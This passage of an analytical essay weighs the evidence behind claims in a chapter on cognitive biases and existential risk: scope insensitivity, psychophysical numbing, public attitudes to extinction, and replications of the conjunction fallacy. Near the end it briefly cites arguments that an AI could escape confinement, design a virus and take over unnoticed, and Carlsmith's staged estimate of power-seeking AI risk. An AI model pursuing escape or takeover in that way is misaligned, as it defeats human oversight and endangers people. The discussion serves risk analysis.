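Doubt about the scenario is the best supported of these explanations. Lopes and Kipperberg told subjects that a spill was certain within ten years unless the government acted, but the subjects later put the chance at 54% on average for the smallest spill and 27% for the largest. People who think a disaster unlikely have less reason to pay to prevent it, so greater doubt about larger spills offset part of the effect of size. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, the estimated payments became 1,020 and 2,394 kroner, and the elasticity, calculated with logarithms, rose from 0.12 to 0.19. Similar doubts may affect large programmes.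 In a survey on preserving Kentucky horse farms, people valued saving all the farms less than saving three-quarters of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible.

The wording of a questionnaire also affects sensitivity to scope. Elena Ojea and Maria Loureiro found in a 2011 meta-analysis that payments respond more to scope when surveys describe the change in absolute quantities, so the percentages on the bird questionnaire probably did make payments less sensitive to the number of birds.

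### Whether payment should be proportional

Proportional payment is a poor standard for a single household. If $80 a year is right for 2,000 birds, the proportional payment for 200,000 is $8,000 a year. More than half the shoppers in the 200,000-bird group had household incomes of $35,000 or less. The researchers also deleted any answer above a quarter of household income, so they would have deleted a proportional answer of $8,000 from anyone whose household earned less than $32,000.

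A larger amount is also not always better. Heberlein and colleagues asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about populations of 300 and 800 wolves, and someone could reasonably welcome 300 but object to 800. They also suggested that people may know and like a nearby chain of lakes better than the whole region that contains it. In such cases, people who would pay little for the larger good may be reporting what they want.

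Also, the surveys measured how much people would pay, while Yudkowsky's explanation of neglect is about how much they care. Someone may believe that 200,000 deaths are a hundred times as bad as 2,000 and still offer $80 in both cases, because that is what the household can spare or what seems a fair share of the cost.

A standard closer to proportionality makes sense for a government or charity that must divide a fixed sum among causes. If two programmes cost the same, it should normally choose the one that saves more birds. People do better at such choices when they can see the alternatives. Carson reports that when researchers ask the same person about several amounts, people almost always value the larger amounts more highly. Critics reply that respondents may only be trying to look consistent. But in Michael Hanemann's survey on raising the water level of Mono Lake in California, people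 valued the first two rises highly and the third very little. The third would have toppled many of the lake's rock towers, so respondents were evidently considering the consequences and not just paying more for more water.

The better-supported claim may be enough for Yudkowsky's explanation of neglect. At an elasticity of 0.2, people would pay only about four times as much to prevent a danger a thousand times as large. Applying this to extinction assumes that people respond to human deaths roughly as they respond to birds and oil spills. Only experiments on lives saved and on extinction can test that assumption.

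## How people value large numbers of human lives

The biases chapter moves from birds to people in a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". He argues that people perceive death tolls on a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase adds the same amount of concern. If one death is zero on this scale, 100 million deaths are eight steps up and the deaths of all eight billion people are just under ten, so extinction would seem only about a quarter worse than a disaster that killed 100 million.

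Besides the survey on chlorinated water, Yudkowsky cites two papers from the 1990s for this step. The logarithmic scale comes from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), in which Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues proposed that people respond to deaths much as they respond to light or sound. A small change in brightness is easier to notice in a dim room than in a bright one. They called the equivalent for human lives "psychophysical numbing".

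### Refugees, aircraft and diseases

In their first experiment, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small developing country and compared aid programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each supply clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a domestic programme on roads or jobs, rather than with each other, and marked their preference on a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees. Ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When the researchers later asked students to compare the two camps directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger.

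In the next experiment, which did not include the domestic programmes, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification aircraft that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whatever the size of the camp. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students would have sent the aircraft to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59% of the time. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded the 17% who wrongly believed that the aircraft would save substantially more people in a small camp.

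Both experiments hold the number of lives saved constant and change the number at risk, so they do not measure how concern grows with the death toll. A logarithmic scale predicts the result, because going from 11,000 deaths to 6,500 is a bigger step on it than going from 250,000 to 245,500, but so does a preference for solving a large share of a problem. The aircraft questionnaire encouraged people to think in shares by describing the aid as raising the supply from 5% to 50% of what patients needed in a small camp, but from 5% to only 7% in a large one. If people judge by shares, the finding may not apply to extinction in the way the chapter suggests, since a programme that prevented extinction would save everyone at risk.

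In a third experiment, the preference changed when students compared treatments side by side. Another 165 students first said how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds gave a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The same students then ranked three treatments with the expected results shown together. This time 60% ranked them by lives saved, preferring to save 20,000 people out of 290,000 over 10,000 out of 15,000, and only 16% ranked them by the proportion saved.

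### What happened on repetition

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated the first two experiments in five preregistered studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured the effect of camp size by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting aside variation explained by the other factors in the design. The aircraft result replicated in both studies that tested it, with effects of 0.62 and 0.24 against an original 0.55. The result for domestic programmes did not replicate in the other three, where people instead preferred to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp. The effects in this opposite direction were 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, against an original 0.14.

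The verdict for psychophysical numbing is therefore "mixed". Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the reversal, including which alternatives people compare the programmes with and how strongly they favour their own country. If the direction of the effect depends on those alternatives, it is hard to attribute the effect to a fixed feature of human perception. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did so when they called numbing "ingrained in the workings of our cognitive and perceptual systems".

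The more direct evidence about death tolls is a study of wars by Craig Summers and colleagues, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe in their introduction. Subjects judged the magnitude of wars with different numbers of deaths, and their judgements rose in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. This exponent is the same measure as the elasticity used for the bird survey, and it is a little above the 0.22 for chlorinated water. It means that a tenfold increase in deaths roughly doubles the perceived magnitude, and the deaths of eight billion people would seem about four times as bad as the deaths of 100 million. That is a severe compression, but much milder than the chapter's logarithmic scale implies. The compression nearly vanished when the researchers gave the same losses as deaths per day instead of per war, which raised the exponent to 0.99.

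The chapter's other source is *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996), which Yudkowsky cites for the finding that a tenfold change in lives saved had no effect. Its 11 experiments generally counted against explaining such results by moral satisfaction, limited budgets, or people treating the question as a request for a contribution. The results fitted an account in which the type of good is more prominent in people's minds than its quantity. Baron similarly concluded in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997) that people often answer according to how important something seems, without regard to how much of it is on offer. On this account, people hardly consider the number of lives because they are answering whether saving lives matters, not because large numbers have numbed them.

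### One victim and many

Paul Slovic, one of Fetherstonhaugh's co-authors, later made a stronger claim in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007). He argued that statistics of mass murder, however large the numbers, don't produce feeling and so don't motivate action. Much of the support for this view came from the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one identified person, such as a named starving child, than to a cause described in statistics. The chapter does not mention the effect, but it became a standard part of advice on charitable appeals.

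The identifiable victim effect has fared badly. Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic and found an effect size of 0.000 (partial eta squared), with a 95% confidence interval that reached only 0.003. FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists the replication as failed in its atlas entry for the original paper, *Sympathy and callousness*. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 22 experiments had already found only a weak correlation of 0.05, which fell to 0.002 when Maier and colleagues corrected it for publication bias. These results justify a verdict of "failed", but they concern how people respond to a story compared with statistics, and don't show how people compare a thousand deaths with a million.

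### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

The experimental literature on extinction that Yudkowsky wanted in 2006 now exists, though it is small. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based the experiments in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Subjects ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put them in that order, as most did, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the latter means finding extinction uniquely bad, because only extinction rules out recovery.

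Four other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, participants were told that humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, as long as it did not die out.

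| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Every difference from the plain version was statistically significant except the one for sterility in the US. Among 28 people who considered extinction risk the most important cause and gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version.

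The majority answer to the plain question is not evidence of numbing, because someone who cared about every death equally and about nothing else would also call the first difference greater. 80% of humanity is four times as many people as the remaining 20%. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The effect of the reminder supports the claim about neglect, although the reminder also hinted at which answer the experimenters had in mind. Even with the reminder, half the British respondents and most of the Americans did not change to the other answer. They may doubt that the future will be good, or may not consider the absence of future people a loss comparable to the deaths of living ones.

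The surveys also suggest that only a minority of people hold a view that Yudkowsky described anecdotally. He thought that extinction belonged to a "separate magisterium" for many people, who would never hurt a child but would say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. In a preliminary study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, let people answer "neither good nor bad". Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese samples chose "bad", 21% to 27% chose "neither", and fewer than one in ten chose "good".

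### Dividing a budget among extinction risks

People who want to prevent extinction can still make poor choices about how to do it. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) examines how people divide money among several dangers, any one of which could end humanity. Suppose there are two independent dangers and a budget of $100 million. Spending the full budget on danger A would raise humanity's chance of surviving it from 4% to 9%, while spending it all on danger B would raise the chance of surviving that danger from 40% to 80%. Spending part of the budget on either danger would produce a proportional part of the gain.

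Humanity has to survive both dangers, so the planner must multiply the two chances of survival. If each danger instead threatened a different town of the same size, the planner would add up the expected survivors and spend everything on B, where the money raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points, compared with 5 for A.

| Spending | Survive A | Survive B | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
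| Nothing | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| All on B | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| All on A | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| $60 million on A, $40 million on B | 7% | 56% | 3.9% |

Spending the full budget on A more than doubles one of the survival chances being multiplied, while spending it on B only doubles the other. To find the best split, Elga and colleagues divide each survival chance by the gain that the full budget would buy, which gives 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 for A and 0.40/0.40 = 1.0 for B. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio, and then be split so that the ratios stay equal. With $60 million for A and $40 million for B, both ratios reach 1.4.

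In the experiments, 2,072 Americans each divided $100 million among three dangers in six problems of this kind. They rightly gave more to dangers that money could reduce easily, but they divided the budget too evenly and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster did not help, and neither did telling people how many times larger the full budget would make each chance of survival.

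This mistake matters less when the risks are low. The survival chances in the experiments ran from 1% to 99%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, removing one percentage point of risk from the first makes the chance of surviving both 0.91 × 0.99, or 90.09%, while removing it from the second makes it 0.90 × 1.00, or 90%. With risks this low, simply adding up the gains gives almost the right answer. Elga and colleagues also assumed that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, but where returns diminish, dividing money more evenly makes more sense. The mistake has nothing to do with numbing, since every danger in the task would kill everyone.

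### Numbing, disbelief or values

People may neglect the risk of extinction for simpler reasons than the one the chapter gives. They may not believe that extinction is likely, or they may believe it and care more about other things.

Recent surveys suggest that most people do not dismiss the possibility of human extinction. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people to estimate the chance of extinction within about a century, and the median answers were 5% and 15%, respectively. About three-quarters in each country said at least 1%. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Such answers depend heavily on the wording, though, and someone who puts the chance at 5% would not normally call it likely. In older studies that asked when humanity would die out, if ever, a slight majority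 did not expect it to happen at all, and most of the others put it at least 500 years away.

Even people who consider the risk of human extinction substantial do not rank it first among social issues. Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought the chance of extinction would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

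Insensitivity to scale may explain part of that high threshold. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it deserved the highest priority. Answering this question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people had not fully accounted for the difference in scale until they were prompted to compare the two. But their priorities did not change significantly. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue such as health care) to 3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it. In another experiment, with 568 other people, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes, and their priorities did not change either.

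Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. There is some reason to doubt this, because their two control groups averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on nearly the same question. But making the scale vivid changed people's thresholds and not their priorities, and if numbing were the main obstacle, it should have changed both.

That leaves values as the most plausible of the three explanations, though also the least tested. People may put relieving present suffering before protecting the future, which would fit the answers to Parfit's question. Coleman and colleagues list not having examined this preference rigorously as a limitation. People may also expect the money to achieve little, even if they believe the risk can be reduced. In the first American sample, 92% agreed that humanity could do something to reduce it at least slightly.

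None of the three explains why governments spend less than people say they want. The median American in that sample guessed that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and thought it should spend 11%. Protection from extinction is a public good. People benefit whether or not they pay for it, so everyone has a reason to leave the cost to others. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds an economic model in which the risk itself makes people impatient, because they may not be alive to consume later. People may also be waiting for someone else to react, as the chapter's section on bystander apathy proposes.

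## The conjunction fallacy

People may also neglect a danger because they misjudge how likely it is. The biases chapter describes an error people often make, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more probable than "A" alone. This can never be true, because every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true. Yudkowsky concluded that adding detail to a forecast can make it sound more likely while making it less likely, and that this distorts how people judge both frightening and reassuring scenarios.

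### Linda, the forecasters and the die

The best-known example involves Linda, a fictional woman who is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She has a philosophy degree, and as a student she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 Canadian students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

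Tversky and Kahneman explained this by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge something's probability by how well it matches a typical case. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. When other students ranked a list of such statements by how much Linda resembled each type of person, their average ranks correlated 0.98 with the average probability ranks. When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

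Professional forecasters made a similar error at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

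A third experiment avoided the word "probability" by offering a bet. A die has four green faces (G) and two red ones (R), and someone rolls it 20 times. Students picked one of three sequences, and would win $25 if it turned up on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Each roll is green with probability 2/3 and red with probability 1/3. Starting from any given roll, the chance of RGRRR is (2/3) × (1/3)⁴ = 2/243. GRGRRR is the same sequence with an extra G in front, so its chance is 2/3 of that, or 4/729. Whenever GRGRRR appears, RGRRR has appeared too, so a bet on the longer sequence can win only if a bet on the shorter one would also win. Over 20 rolls, the shorter sequence has about a 12% chance of appearing and the longer one about 8%. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one. It has a larger share of greens, which makes it look more typical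 of a mostly green die.

### What subjects thought the question meant

A common objection is that people who read the two statements about Linda side by side take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". They can then judge "feminist bank teller" more likely without making a logical mistake. They only need to think that a bank teller with Linda's past is probably a feminist, which is reasonable.

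Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this reading. They had 119 new subjects rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. They then reworded the other statement to make clear that Linda could be a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. The error rate dropped to 57%, which suggests that the reading explains some of the original answers but not most.

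*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviewed later attempts, which gave a wide range of results. In one study, adding a separate option for a bank teller who is not a feminist hardly changed the error rate (from 80% to 77%). In another, rewording the statement cut the error rate from 75% to 21%, though the subjects were predicting Linda's life in ten years' time. Don Dulany and Denis Hilton asked 61 people how they had understood "bank teller". About half had broken the conjunction rule, but only 26% had done so while reading the statement literally. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that between 20% and 50% of subjects read "not a feminist" into the question.

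The objection does not work for Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on 103 hospital doctors. The doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, was to have them. The instructions reminded them that the patient could have several. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. Afterwards, 62 doctors answered a question about how they had interpreted the symptoms, and 60 said they had taken each to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

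Hertwig and Gigerenzer had a different doubt about the word "probable". In everyday speech it can mean "plausible" or "believable", and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely mathematical. They asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements and then explain the word to an imaginary foreigner. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. But the students explained the word after ranking the statements, so some may have been describing how they had answered rather than how they had first understood the word.

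In a stronger test, students first rated how typical Linda was of each category and then judged the probabilities. Because they had already used the description to rate typicality, they had less reason to take "probable" to mean "typical". The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud, although each group had only 22 to 24 people.

This account is closer to Tversky and Kahneman's than the dispute suggests. In both, people answer a question about fit instead of one about mathematical probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think this is often a sensible interpretation of what the experimenter wants, while Tversky and Kahneman think people would make the same substitution even if they understood the question.

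### Counting people

Tversky and Kahneman also found a version of the problem that most people get right. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions were how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake, and the rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

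Tversky and Kahneman thought counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the wording mattered more, because "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. They asked students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, or both, and only 3 of 23 broke the conjunction rule. Removing the number 200 made little difference (4 of 25). But when they asked for the probability that a woman picked at random from the 200 fitted each description, 16 of 24 broke the rule. This supports their explanation, though the samples were again small.

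Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people do well with counts only when they can compare the two categories. When separate groups each estimated one category, the average for feminist bank tellers was again higher than the average for bank tellers. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was ambiguous. "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is either, so some subjects might have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to include all the feminists.

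### An experiment designed by both sides

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test this together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the experiments and record their predictions before seeing any data. Separate groups of participants each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. A conjunction effect meant that the average estimate was higher for the combined description than for "bank tellers".

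Both men expected no effect for "bank tellers who are feminists", which can hardly mean everyone who is either a bank teller or a feminist. Hertwig also expected none for "bank tellers and are feminists", because this wording excludes that reading too. Kahneman expected an effect for that wording and for "feminist bank tellers", because he thought people would still picture a typical feminist bank teller and judge how well Linda matched.

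In the first experiment, each subject also estimated the number of high school teachers. The wordings "and are" and "feminist bank tellers" produced an effect, as Kahneman had predicted, but so did "who are", which neither man had expected. Hertwig then proposed removing the question on teachers, and in the second experiment only the plain "and" produced an effect, as he had originally predicted. For the third, Kahneman added five other categories and had subjects rank them all before estimating any numbers, and the effect for "and are" returned.

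The table shows the average estimates, along with those from a later replication that, like the second experiment, included no other categories.

| Description of Linda | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment | Replication (Chandrashekar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
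| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested | not tested |

Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect. He also pointed out that the extra categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for the combination, so an experimenter might create or remove the effect by choosing what else to ask about. Kahneman admitted that he had been completely surprised when the effect disappeared in the second experiment. He suggested that people analyse a description more carefully when they see it alone.

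The replication makes Hertwig's one success look doubtful. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered study of 1,032 people recruited online, with more than 250 in each group, compared with about 96 in the original second experiment. "And are" produced as large an effect as "and" (d = 0.50 and 0.49), even without other categories.

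However, the replication found no conjunction effect for James, a character described as a bohemian college dropout. Subjects estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him would be Republicans and about 15 would be both Republicans and artists. The original experiments had found an effect for James in some conditions but not others. FORRT therefore records the replication as mixed. One possible reason for the missing effect is that "Republican artist" sounds like a contradiction. Tversky and Kahneman had already found few errors when two traits clash, as in a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby.

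### Bets, payment and random error

The fallacy is less common when people bet, but it doesn't disappear, which suggests that misunderstanding the word "probable" isn't the only cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would rather bet on to win a hypothetical $10, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller, compared with 85% when students were asked which statement was more probable.

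The die bet is also ambiguous. R. R. Macdonald suggested that people might think they are betting on the number of reds and greens, in any order. The popular choice would then be correct, because getting two greens in six rolls has a probability of 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green in five. There is some evidence against this. Tversky and Kahneman gave another 88 students an argument for each of the two sequences, and 76% accepted the argument that the longer sequence contains the shorter. Those students seem to have understood that order mattered, though only after someone had drawn their attention to it.

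Ashley Sides, Daniel Osherson and colleagues designed a cleaner test in *On the Reality of the Conjunction Fallacy* (2002). Their subjects bet on statements about future events, worded so that the combined statement could only mean that both parts were true. The fallacy was as common with bets as with questions about probability. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the word "probable" causes the error.

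Payment and discussion reduce the conjunction fallacy. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin reported in 2010 that more than half of their unpaid subjects committed it on the Linda problem, compared with about a third of those offered a little money for a correct answer. When paid subjects could talk in groups of three, only about one in ten did. Offering money for a correct answer also signals that there is one, so the payment may have changed how people understood the question as well as how hard they tried. Either way, people who make a considered forecast together may be much less prone to this error than a student filling in a questionnaire.

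Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate probabilities in a reasonable way but with random error. In their model, someone recalls a set of cases and counts those that fit, but misreads each case with probability d. If the true proportion is p, the average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d. If d is 10%, a true proportion of 5% gives an average estimate of 14%. When "A" and "A and B" are about equally probable, random error will often make "A and B" seem more probable than "A".

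This cannot explain the Linda result by itself. If d is the same for both statements, the average estimate for the combination can't be higher than for the single statement, and random error will put the combination ahead at most half the time. A rate of 85% requires the further assumption that people make more errors when they judge combinations. If d is 20% for the combination, a true probability of 4% becomes an average estimate of 22%, well above the 14% for the single statement.

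The model predicts that if people estimate the chances of A, of B, of both, and of at least one, adding the first two estimates and subtracting the other two will give zero on average, because the errors cancel. Costello and Watts found averages close to zero, which is hard to explain if people ignore probability and judge only by resemblance.

Their model does less well on an experiment by Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo, published in 2013. Participants were told that someone has a degree in violin performance. They were more inclined to rate "an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons" as more probable than "an expert mountaineer" than to make the same error with "an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella". Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so adding that detail barely lowers the probability, and random error should reverse this pair most often. Instead, the errors depended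 on whether the description supported the added detail. That fits judgment by resemblance, but it also fits Tentori and colleagues' own view that people confuse how probable a statement is with how much the evidence supports it.

### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, raised several of these doubts before the biases chapter was published. In August 2006 Yudkowsky posted its section on the conjunction fallacy to SL4, a mailing list on AI and the future, during an argument about forecasts such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Loosemore objected that in normal conversation people would take "bank teller" to mean "not a feminist". Yudkowsky called this an "[o]ld, old, old alternative hypothesis disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday" and told him to read the literature.

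Loosemore also tried the die bet and chose the longer sequence. He blamed haste and the row of Rs, but mentioned that he had compared the proportions of greens and reds. Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly what psychologists mean by judging by representativeness. He had a point, because Loosemore had understood the bet and his account of his reasoning matched the standard explanation.

Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, made a better objection to experiments with separate groups. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Other students gave 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. Loosemore suggested that the first group had not thought of earthquakes, so the two groups were estimating the chances of different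 imagined events.

In his 2007 essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argued that because the groups were separate, forecasters who saw only the suspension of relations could not have taken it to mean "suspension but no invasion". That is true, but it does not answer Loosemore's objection. The two groups' average estimates cannot both be right, since a suspension for any reason must be at least as likely as a suspension following an invasion. But the experiment can't show which one is wrong. Mentioning an invasion may have made the second group too confident or alerted them to a real possibility that the first group had missed.

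Yudkowsky set out his full case in his essay "Conjunction Controversy" (20 September 2007), which Collins (2019) quotes at length in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. He cited the experiments with doctors, separate groups and bets. He called a correlation of 0.99 between resemblance and judged probability the "ultimate proof", and wrote that "[t]he conventional interpretation has been nearly absolutely nailed down". In a summary for the Less Wrong rerun of the essay, readers advised sceptics to ask how the researchers had ruled out another interpretation before assuming that they hadn't. One commenter replied that whole fields had gone wrong because everyone assumed that someone else had checked.

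Yudkowsky was right that the error is real. Some people break the conjunction rule even when they read the statements literally, when they bet, or when they are experts in the subject, and a large preregistered study replicated the Linda effect. But he was wrong to dismiss the conversational reading, which explains a substantial minority of the answers to the original question. Evidence for that explanation had been published seven years before he told Loosemore that researchers had disproved it.

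He also overstated the case for resemblance. We would expect a near-perfect correlation if people used the heuristic, but we would expect it equally if they took "probable" to mean "plausible", or if they sensibly treated the description as evidence about most of the statements. Resemblance also doesn't explain the errors in the health survey, which gave no description of the men. Tversky and Kahneman attributed those errors to the link between age and heart attacks, and the error rate fell from 58% to 29% when the statement combined one man's heart attack with another man's age. The verdict on the conjunction fallacy is "holds but means something narrower", because its frequency depends heavily on the wording and resemblance is one of several causes.

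### What a detailed forecast is worth

The biases chapter's advice on scenarios depends mostly on the probability rule, which is true whatever subjects think about Linda. Yudkowsky argued that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnology attack by China than for a defence against such attacks from any source, although the general defence covers more cases. He also warned against reassurances that depend on several claims all being true. In "Burdensome Details", another essay from September 2007, he advised readers to notice every "and" in a prediction and lower its probability for each one. Adding three details to a story, each with an even chance of being true given the story so far, reduces its probability to one-eighth of the original.

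This advice applies only if the forecaster is asserting every detail. Loosemore pointed out that futurists often list several contributing trends, or partly independent arguments for one conclusion, without claiming that all of them must hold. Someone who describes an AI that takes over by designing a virus may be offering it as an example of how a takeover could happen. If that exact story is improbable, that is not a reason to doubt the general claim, although a vivid example may make the claim sound more likely than it should. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

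The chapter's other claim, based on different experiments, is that people overestimate the chance of a long chain of events and underestimate the chance that at least one of many events will happen. In 1973, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people three bets on coloured marbles, and they ranked them in reverse order of the chance of winning. They preferred drawing red seven times running from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to drawing it once from a bag that was half red (50%). They also preferred the single draw to getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%).

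The figures of 48% and 52% hold for draws of marbles because the draws are independent, but causes of extinction may not be. Without independence, the chance that seven events with a 90% chance each all happen can be anything from 30% to 90%, and the chance that at least one of seven events with a 10% chance each happens can be anything from 10% to 70%. If the same failure of government would let several dangers through, they will tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one will be lower than if they were independent.

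Listing many dangers can also bias estimates in the opposite direction. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When people estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. Someone who reads a long list of ways AI could go wrong may therefore overestimate the total risk.

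Each side of the debate on AI risk accuses the other of relying on a chain of assumptions. In 2016 Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, described the sceptics' argument that a catastrophe requires an AI to escape its confinement, become powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone notices. He replied that there are many routes to catastrophe and that any one would be enough. Nate Soares, then head of the institute Yudkowsky had founded, went further in 2022, arguing that survival is what needs many things to go right.

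In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky had warned in 2016 against putting much trust in such calculations, and called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky thought that people who multiply stages tend to forget that passing the early ones makes the later ones more likely, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook routes that bypass a stage. Raising the probability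 of each of six stages from 60% to 90% raises the overall probability from about 5% to 53%.

This warning is compatible with the 2008 chapter because the two concern different tasks. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the chance of each draw and overestimated the chance of the whole series. Silver had to guess the chance of each stage, and then multiplied correctly. Multiplying correctly prevents the first error but doesn't correct guesses that are too low. Yudkowsky supported his warning with a failed forecast rather than an experiment, so how often people make this mistake is unknown. The warning is a reason to check two things about Carlsmith's estimate that the Linda experiments can't settle: whether each of the six steps is really necessary, and whether each step's probability takes the earlier steps into account.

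## The planning fallacy and overconfident estimates

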